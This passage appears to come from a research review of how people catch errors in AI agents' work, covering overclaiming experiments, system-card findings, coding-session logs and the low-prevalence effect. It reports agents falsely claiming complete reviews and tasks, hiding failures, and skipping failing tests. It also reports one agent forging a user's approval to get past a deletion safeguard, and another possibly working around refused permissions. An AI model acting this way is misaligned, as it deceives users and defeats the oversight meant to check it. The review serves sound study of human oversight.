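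The same researchers studied 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 (4%) misreported which actions the agent had taken. Overstated results are probably the more common problem, but the sample includes only errors that somebody caught, and false claims about actions might be rare in it because users seldom notice them.

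*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested incomplete searches under controlled conditions. Twelve models reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to read them all, and the researchers asked the agents how much they had covered. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

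Agents still left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In more than half of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a full review. The results for six of the models, with 100 runs each, show that they misled in different ways:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
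| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Grok-4.6 made few false claims, usually because it didn't mention the files it had skipped. A user could check every statement in such a report, find them all true, and still not learn that the agent had skipped any files.

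The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but their users would have known that the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and developers have since released newer models. The clearest lesson is that an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE*'s tests of building and improving agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, although with so few reports, the true rate of contradicted admissions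 could be as high as 16%.

### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. For its June 2026 card, Anthropic asked models to summarize a record of coding work that contained clear failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and measured how often they didn't mention the failures. Earlier Claude models left them out more than half the time. Claude Mythos 5 omitted them far less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog's review of the card, reports a rate of 4.6% for Mythos 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

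Anthropic had selected records in which another model had already misled the user, so the older models' rates are probably higher than in normal work. But the test was also easy in one respect, because the records were short and the failures were in plain view. Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs of the file-review experiment. A model that is good at reporting a failed test it has just seen may still be bad at tracking what it hasn't read.

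Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version states that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it had completed tasks. In one case from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before the agent could delete something, and the agent made up that approval in the user's name. An agent can therefore falsify the record of human oversight as well as the record of its own work, though such attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

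OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Its system card advises users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly over long runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* doubts that this would protect users much, because many don't know enough about the work. Reading the final report would be an even weaker safeguard, because in the file-review experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in 94% of their incomplete runs.

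### Which failures users expect to notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked users how noticeable different failures are. They first built a taxonomy of 23 categories in seven groups from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, of which 4,367 described an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. They left out cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task, so an ordinary wrong answer doesn't count unless the agent also misbehaved, for example by misreporting its work.

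| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or leaves the approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Makes changes outside the task | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flatters the user or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
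| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass | 1.9% |

Agents' false reports about their own actions (*execution misrepresentation* in the taxonomy) made up 10.3% of all the failures. One user found that an agent had updated only 14 of 15 files after reporting that it had updated them all. These shares are based on what people posted, so they leave out failures that users missed.

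The researchers then recruited 73 people with a lot of experience using agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated from 1 to 5 how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. People tended to expect the more serious categories to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Execution misrepresentation was among those rated both serious and hard to notice.

But these ratings are people's expectations, and actual detection rates could be quite different. Each scenario described the failure, so nobody had to find one. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, and a rating of 2 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular share of errors caught. People may also be poor judges of what they would notice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were usually confident even when their solution still had a defect.

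People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. But people could report experiencing a failure only if they had noticed it at least once, so anyone who missed it every time would have answered that it had never happened to them. This could explain the difference, though experience may also teach users what to look for.

An experiment could directly measure how often people notice an agent's false reports about its own work by showing them a mix of accurate and false reports, letting them check the trace, and recording which reports they reject.

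### Linking claims to evidence

When Mittal and colleagues asked people what they would do after an agent misrepresented its work, a common answer was to check the work manually. One participant routinely reviewed the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. The researchers suggest that interfaces could help by showing evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots or a short replay.

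Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking the agent's claims to the log. A claim about an action, such as "I pushed the changes", would link to the command that did it. A claim about an outcome, such as "All tests pass", would link to the action that verified it. If the log contained no such action, the interface would mark the claim as unverified. In the case where the agent only searched the test files, the user would see the mark without reading the log.

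Links would help less when an agent ran a check but concluded too much from it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives several examples. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another reported that its fix was running and healthy on the live service, but the health check was for the previous version. In both cases, the interface could link the claim to a real check that passed, which might make the claim more convincing unless the link also showed what the agent had checked and which version.

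HANSEL and the new display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues both showed people the evidence behind an answer, and both made them more confident without clearly improving their accuracy. Neither display marked claims that the agent had taken no action to verify, so these results give reason to worry about the proposal but don't test it directly.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had evidence of the defect in front of them usually fixed it. Linking could help if it showed people such evidence, but a link to a passing test would not have exposed any of those defects.

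A separate program could check whether the evidence supports the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes one called FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record of the work. It flagged 87% of the claims the researchers had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its flags were correct. When simply asked to find such claims, the same model flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. For the 2,356 claims in the test, FaithDetector's scores imply roughly 60 missed problems and 40 false alarms.

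The researchers tested FaithDetector against their own judgements rather than with users, who might ignore its warnings or stop checking claims it hadn't flagged. The MUSE experiment is a reason for caution, because people who had an easier way to act on warnings fixed more of the flagged problems but did not complete more tasks successfully.

Links and a claim checker would not help much with what the agent leaves out. If it skips nine of forty files and doesn't claim to have read them all, there is no false claim to flag. An interface could count the opened files from the log and show "31 of 40 files opened" beside the report. The file-review experiment counted opened files automatically, without relying on the agent's account or another model's judgement. A single line was enough for a file to count as opened, so the count would not show whether the agent had read the files properly, but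 it would help the user decide where to start looking.

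## What happens to detection when errors are rare

As agents improve, users have fewer errors to catch. That sounds like easier work, but people tend to miss a larger share of things that seldom appear. The main experiments with agents and code can't show whether this happens with agents, because participants saw plenty of errors in all of them:

| Experiment | What people judged | Share with an error |
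|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three displays | Finished agent runs | 67% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, controlled study | Finished agent runs | 50% |
| HANSEL | Finished agent runs | 50% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | An agent's code | 67%, half of them silent |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions about code | 50% |
| He and colleagues | An agent's plans | 50% |
| Experiment on permission policies | An agent's actions | 39% |

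Researchers have a practical reason to make errors common in these studies. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people judged 24 wrong outputs and 24 correct ones with each display. If only 5% of the outputs had been wrong, the researchers would have needed 480 judgements per display to include 24 errors. At four minutes each, that is 32 hours of reviewing instead of about three. But users of a good agent encounter far fewer errors than these participants did. The top entry on GAIA's leaderboard gets less than 7% of answers wrong.

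A literature search found no experiment that varied how often an agent was wrong and measured how many of its errors people caught. Anthis and colleagues varied the number of errors people saw, but measured their willingness to use the tool afterwards. The evidence on rare errors therefore comes from other tasks, mostly searching for things in images.

### Weapons, cancers and phishing emails

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in cluttered images somewhat like baggage X-rays. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When 1% did, they missed 30%, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

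Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Only the fourth set contained many banned objects. The screeners were better at finding the objects in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again. Since the fourth set came after three others, practice may explain part of the improvement.

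The best evidence from people doing their real job comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that the share of all the radiologists' cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 test cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

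| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c, calculated from these rates | +0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the signs were visible in the images.

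Evans and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison: the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the setting changed along with the prevalence. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would make the difference harder to explain without prevalence. The lower d′ in the clinic is weak evidence of lower sensitivity because it pools single readings by 14 people.

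People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An agent that makes a mistake in one run out of ten may make a given kind of mistake in only one run out of a thousand.

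Sorting email is the computer task closest to supervising an agent. In a study by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), people handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. *Hacking The Human* describes a "prevalence paradox", in which a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest.

But the experiment had only 33 participants, all of them students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Each participant in the 1% condition saw only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for that condition is based on about 33 attacks. Other phishing tests have the same problem as the agent experiments. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, for instance, used 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones.

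### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect. When targets are rare, people may demand more evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion), or they may stop searching sooner. In the Lyon example, a user with a stricter criterion might see the word "non-refundable" and decide that it's probably fine. A user who stops searching sooner would never open the page with the rates.

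When targets are rare, people usually miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, which is evidence of a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was much stricter at low prevalence than at around 50% (g = 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity hardly differed (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

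A change in the decision criterion, c, doesn't rule out a shorter search. People who stop early also have fewer chances to mistake a harmless object for a target, so their false alarm rate can fall even if they demand the same amount of evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know where people looked and for how long.

People look at fewer objects as targets become rarer, according to eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. But making people search longer has not solved the problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed attempts, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them the parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

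In one experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people who searched for rare letters. Under ordinary conditions, people missed 32% of the targets. In a little over half of these misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but didn't recognise it. The experiment didn't test whether that split changes with how rare the targets are.

Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for a tool among grey pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half the people could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

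| Share of images with a tool | Missed without the correction key | Missed with the correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the key, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. Many people had apparently noticed the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit. This explanation fits fast decisions best, and responses in this experiment averaged less than three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it would apply to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

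In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared target prevalences of 10% and 50% in 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses in attention.

### The ideal criterion for rare errors

A stricter criterion can be reasonable when errors are rare. Most suspicious-looking outputs are then correct, so a reviewer who wants to minimise the total harm from her mistakes should demand more evidence before flagging one.

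Let p be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Suppose an output looks suspicious to degree x, and let w(x) and r(x) be how common that degree of suspicion is among wrong and right outputs. The expected cost of accepting the output is then proportional to p × w(x) × M, and that of rejecting it to (1 − p) × r(x) × A. The reviewer should reject it when accepting would cost more, which is when:

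w(x) / r(x) > [(1 − p) / p] × (A / M)

The right-hand side is called β. Taking logarithms gives:

ln β = ln[(1 − p) / p] + ln(A / M)

Under the equal-variance assumption, suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 for correct outputs and on d′ for wrong ones. The logarithm of w(x) / r(x) is then d′ × (x − d′/2). At the reviewer's threshold, x − d′/2 is the criterion c, so the ideal criterion is:

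c = ln β / d′

A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, for whom missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct output, would catch 77% of the errors when half of the outputs are wrong, because ln β is 0 and so c is 0. When 5% are wrong, ln β is ln 19, or 2.94, and c is 1.96. She would then catch about 11% of the errors, although her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones hasn't changed.

| Prevalence of errors | Ideal c (d′ = 1.5) | Errors caught (d′ = 1.5) | Errors caught (d′ = 3) |
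|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 93% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 43% | 85% |
| 5% | 1.96 | 11% | 70% |
| 1% | 3.06 | 1% | 49% |

Catching only 11% of the errors could be ideal because it keeps total mistakes low. Suppose she checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. With her criterion at 0, she would catch 39 errors, miss 11 and reject about 215 correct outputs, making about 226 mistakes in total. With the ideal criterion, she would make only about 48, nearly all of them misses.

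The last column of the table shows why better evidence matters so much when errors are rare. When 5% of items are wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 can still catch 70% of the errors. The programmers who judged assertions had a d′ of only about 0.62. If 5% of the assertions were wrong, and missing an error were as bad as rejecting a correct assertion, they would do best to accept nearly all of them without reading them.

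Misses and false alarms are usually not equally harmful, however. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, ln(A / M) is −2.94, which exactly cancels the effect of 5% prevalence, so the ideal c returns to 0 and the reviewer again catches 77% of the errors. That would be the right detection rate if, for example, sending back a correct hotel booking wasted €5 worth of time and a missed error cost €95. A low detection rate is therefore a problem mainly when missed errors are much more harmful than needless objections, as in cancer screening or when an agent can delete files.

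People raise their criterion, c, by less than the ideal amount. In the mammography study, c was 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, while the formula gives a rise of at least 2.6 if the seriousness of a miss relative to a false alarm is the same in both places. In the search for tools, without the correction key, c rose by about 0.78 when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, compared with an ideal rise of 1.04. The 0.78 is a rough estimate because people made only about six false alarms at 2% prevalence and many of their misses were slips.

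The 11% figure is therefore not a forecast for users of agents. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who shifted only halfway to the ideal criterion would catch about 41% of errors at 5% prevalence. That is still well below 77%, and her criterion would also be too strict if misses were especially harmful.

### Feedback can change the direction of the shift

People have to learn somehow that targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 51 people judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the scale dropped from 50% to 10%. When people were told after each dot whether they were right, they became less willing to call a dot blue, as in the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, they became more willing. Sensitivity hardly changed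 in either case. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and start to say "yes" more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and start to say "yes" less.

Earlier work by Levari and colleagues found the same broadening when people judged, without feedback, whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. Judging proposals is closer to reading an agent's work than searching an X-ray is, so users of a very reliable agent might start objecting to trivial things instead of missing more errors.

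Feedback doesn't fully determine the direction of the shift. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found that people missed targets more often when they were rare. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift towards strictness. In the only publication with summaries after each block of trials, the shift did not clearly differ from that without feedback.

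An agent's user often gets better feedback when she rejects its work than when she accepts it. If she rejects a correct booking, she will probably find out when she checks it again, but if she accepts a wrong one, she may not find out for weeks, or ever. She could therefore learn that her objections are usually a waste of time without learning how many errors she misses, which would push her towards accepting more. No experiment with agents seems to have tested this.

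### Remedies

When errors are rare, truthful feedback after each decision is a poor remedy for missed errors on its own, since it mostly confirms that nothing was wrong. Feedback that exaggerates people's misses can work. In one mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, it made people too ready to report cancer. But deliberately misleading users about their performance would be hard to justify.

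A more promising method is to give people short periods in which targets are common, with feedback. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs, only this one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also increased false alarms, as would be expected if people became more willing to report a target.

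Planted test cases apply the same idea throughout the session. Airports in many countries already use a system called *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts fake images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and their employers use the results to monitor performance and decide who needs more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets also improves detection of the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a target in 10% of the displays. They added 50 displays with feedback to every 250 ordinary ones, either spread throughout or grouped in a burst. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays. False alarms didn't measurably increase, but they were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to see.

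In a second experiment, 160 people searched for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the planted displays. The more often a letter appeared there, the more people improved at finding it. When all the planted displays contained one letter, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen more often. They didn't look at more items overall.

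Planting calculation mistakes in an agent's work might teach users to check calculations while they continued to overlook missing search results. Users would also have much more to check. In the first experiment, planted displays spread throughout the session raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% with an agent that errs in 5 of 100 outputs, the interface would have to add about 27 faulty outputs for every 100 real ones. It would also have to withdraw each planted error before it could do harm, whether or not the user noticed it.

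Evidence is mixed on whether having a second person check the same work helps. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second check reduced the low-prevalence effect and one in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more people's judgements reduced misses in every condition but one, where 10% of items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them. This can happen with a majority vote. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of errors, the majority will miss only 22%, but if each misses 60%, the majority will miss 65%.

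The alternative is to reject an output if any reviewer objects. Three reviewers who each miss 60% of errors would miss only 22% as a group. But if each rejected 5% of correct outputs, the group would reject 14% of them. All these figures assume that the reviewers fail independently, but two people who both rely on the agent's self-report will tend to miss the same errors.

Another remedy, suggested by the formula for the ideal criterion, is to increase the reviewer's penalty for a miss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got better at detecting rare targets when rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. Just telling people that an error would be serious may help less. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the mammography researchers says we have surprisingly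 little voluntary control over the effect.

### What is different about checking an agent

A baggage screener knows what a gun looks like and mostly just has to see it, but an agent's user has to find errors by reasoning. The word "non-refundable," for example, is an error only if the user asked for free cancellation. The letter experiments therefore can't settle whether planted errors would transfer even less well than planted letters, or better by teaching a general habit, such as comparing the result with each part of the request.

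Users also choose how long to check an agent's work, and they can accept a result without opening the trace. People in the visual search experiments had to view each image before continuing. Suppose that checking a result takes four minutes and catches 54% of errors, the rate in the controlled study of Magentic-UI's displays. If half of the results are wrong, a user catches about one error per 15 minutes of checking. If 5% are wrong, catching one takes about two and a half hours, and if 1% are wrong, more than twelve hours, even if the user stays just as careful. For many everyday tasks, it would be reasonable to stop checking long before then. Dissanayake and colleagues also found hints that even a single good result may make people relax.

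Watching an AI agent work live is similar to monitoring security cameras. In a simulation of camera monitoring, people missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and about 25% when 25 occurred in the same time, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). Since the sessions were equally long, fatigue from a long session can't easily explain the difference.

Approval requests are more like baggage screening. In the permission experiment, people who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each decision, not much more than the 3 to 5 seconds screeners typically spend on a bag. At that speed, some approvals may be slips, as in the search for tools. An interface could hold an approved payment for a few seconds and offer an "undo" button, which would help people who realised their mistake just after clicking, but not those who never saw the problem.

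Software can also make errors more common among the results a user checks by choosing which ones to show her. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 results are wrong, and a separate checking program picks out 100 results that include 35 of the errors. The user then has a tenth as many results to check, and 35% of them are wrong instead of 5%. But she will never see the other 15 errors. If she catches 77% of the 35, she finds 27 of the 50, or 54%. This is better than checking all 1,000 results only if the rarity of errors would have lowered her detection rate below 54%.

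## What logs and interviews show about everyday use

Most participants in the experiments knew they were supposed to judge an agent's work. Logs, interviews and usage statistics show what people do when nobody has asked them to look for errors, though they rarely show how many errors the agent made.

### Objections in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest of these records, 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. About 5,800 of the sessions came from SWE-chat, the collection that other researchers used to compare agents' reports with their logs. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as files, which some developers publish along with their code.

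The researchers looked for *misalignment*, meaning a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session whole, since an objection may only make sense in light of an earlier instruction. It proposed 29,896 episodes of misalignment and had to support each one with quotations from the chat.

In a second pass, the model rejected nearly half of these claims because the quotations didn't support them. Often the agent might have done the work outside the visible chat, or the developer had never complained. That left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. Annotators also read 30 sessions to see whether the model had missed any valid episodes, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2, so it seems to have found most of the objections.

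The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms:

| What the agent did | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Added endless scrolling when asked for separate pages | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | Claimed that a feature worked when it didn't | 22.6% |
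| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the wrong year | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed a problem | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed a slide's format when asked why it looked that way | 10.2% |
| Ran a faulty command | Used syntax that the developer's command line didn't accept | 2.9% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several forms.)

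In one case of misreporting, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. In the next message, the developer reported a database error caused by a missing column.

In about 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent kept changing the configuration of a login system and, according to the developer, destroyed user data. These shares are rough, because the model's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. The sample also favours mild cases, because a developer who notices an error early can stop it before it does much harm, while an unnoticed error might cause damage weeks later, outside the chat.

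The paper's abstract reports that 91.5% of visible resolutions required the user to correct the agent, but the chat showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes (1,504). Of those, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Fixes after an objection therefore occurred in about 8.5% of all episodes. For most of the others, the chat doesn't show whether anybody fixed the problem.

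The definition of misalignment also makes a high figure almost inevitable, because it excludes mistakes that an agent notices and fixes before the developer objects. The 91.5% is therefore poor evidence that agents rarely correct themselves.

### Errors that leave no objection

The same definition makes it impossible to calculate a detection rate from these logs. Suppose two developers use agents for a month:

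| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent made | 50 | 400 |
| Noticed, with an objection in the chat | 40 | 40 |
| Noticed and fixed without comment | 5 | 20 |
| Never noticed | 5 | 340 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 15% |

Each log contains 40 episodes, so the two developers look the same, although A catches nearly everything and B misses most errors.

The shares of the different forms have the same weakness, because they count only the errors that developers object to. If an agent breaks 100 rules and makes 100 coding mistakes, and the developer objects to 60 of the first and 20 of the second, rule-breaking will make up 75% of the episodes but only half of the errors. Tang and colleagues expect a bias in this direction, because developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule but may fix a small coding mistake themselves. They also cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat,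 which found that only 44% of the agents' code remained in the versions developers saved. Developers can discard code for many reasons without telling the agent why.

Trends are hard to interpret too. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents improved over that period, but the number would also have fallen if developers had checked less. There were 0.132 episodes per message when people used agents in a code editor and 0.051 in a terminal. Terminal users tend to delegate larger pieces of work, so they may have encountered fewer errors per message or seen less of what the agent did.

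When a developer objected in one session, the next session in the same project also contained an objection 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the developer had not objected. Perhaps the problem persisted, or the developer had become more suspicious. Some developers may also object more often than others.

### What developers say they check

Interviews can reveal some of the checking that logs don't record. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 used agents every day.

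Users rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many had divided the job into pieces small enough to check afterwards, which may be why they saw little need to watch. When users noticed a problem during a run, they often did so from a rough cue, such as the agent taking unusually long.

How carefully the developers reviewed finished work depended on what it was for. One approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on their knowledge of it. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Asking the agent for a repair created more work, because it might change other parts of the code, and the developer then had to review everything again.

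The developers used four rules of thumb to save time. The experiments give reasons to doubt each one, at least as a way to catch silent errors.

Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, which used a much older model, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended with the wrong result.

Some users treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One argued that if people could guarantee good tests, they would no longer need to read the code. That may be true, but the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the automatic checks.

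Developers also skimmed the agent's summary, its stated reasons or the names of the functions it had written. Skimming can reveal a function that doesn't belong but is unlikely to reveal one wrong character in a comparison.

Finally, the developers tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but both could misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

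These shortcuts may still be sensible when errors are rare or easy to fix. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because the developers could only describe the errors they had found.

### How people handle permission requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower decision: whether to let an agent run a command, change a file or access data. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

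About 48% of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. But in response to a different question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Since the answer depends so much on the question, neither the 48% nor the 70% is a good measure of how carefully people read.

The survey is more informative about when people check. About 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater control of the computer, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the code, and shipped it once it worked.

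Extra care with risky requests only helps if the requests look risky. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. In 31 reports, part of the problem was a request that didn't make clear what a command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Automatic approval was part of the problem in 80 reports.

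Where the reports showed whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The last figure is probably too low, because people can only report harm they have noticed. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and typically involved an agent quietly leaking passwords or keys.

Even a correct refusal may not prevent the result the user is worried about. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with OpenAI's Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether it had found another way to do what they had refused. A log would show that the user refused the action, but not whether the refusal prevented the result.

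### What an approval rate can hide

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of permission requests in its coding agent. Anthropic presented this as a sign that approval can become a habit, and as a reason to let software decide which actions may run. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93%.

The company may well be right about habit, but the approval rate can't establish it. Let p be the share of requests that the user should deny, H the share of those that she does deny, and F the share of acceptable requests that she denies. Then:

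share denied = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests and should deny 20 of them. If she denies those 20 and 10 harmless ones, she catches every bad request. If she denies 30 at random, she catches about 3% of the bad ones on average. Her approval rate is 97% in both cases.

When bad requests are common, a low denial rate limits the share of them a user can catch. If 10% of requests are bad, a user who denies only 3% of all requests can catch at most 30% of the bad ones. If 1% are bad, the same user could catch all of them. Researchers can therefore learn little from an approval rate about how carefully users check requests unless they also know how many requests users should have refused. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably safe and routine.

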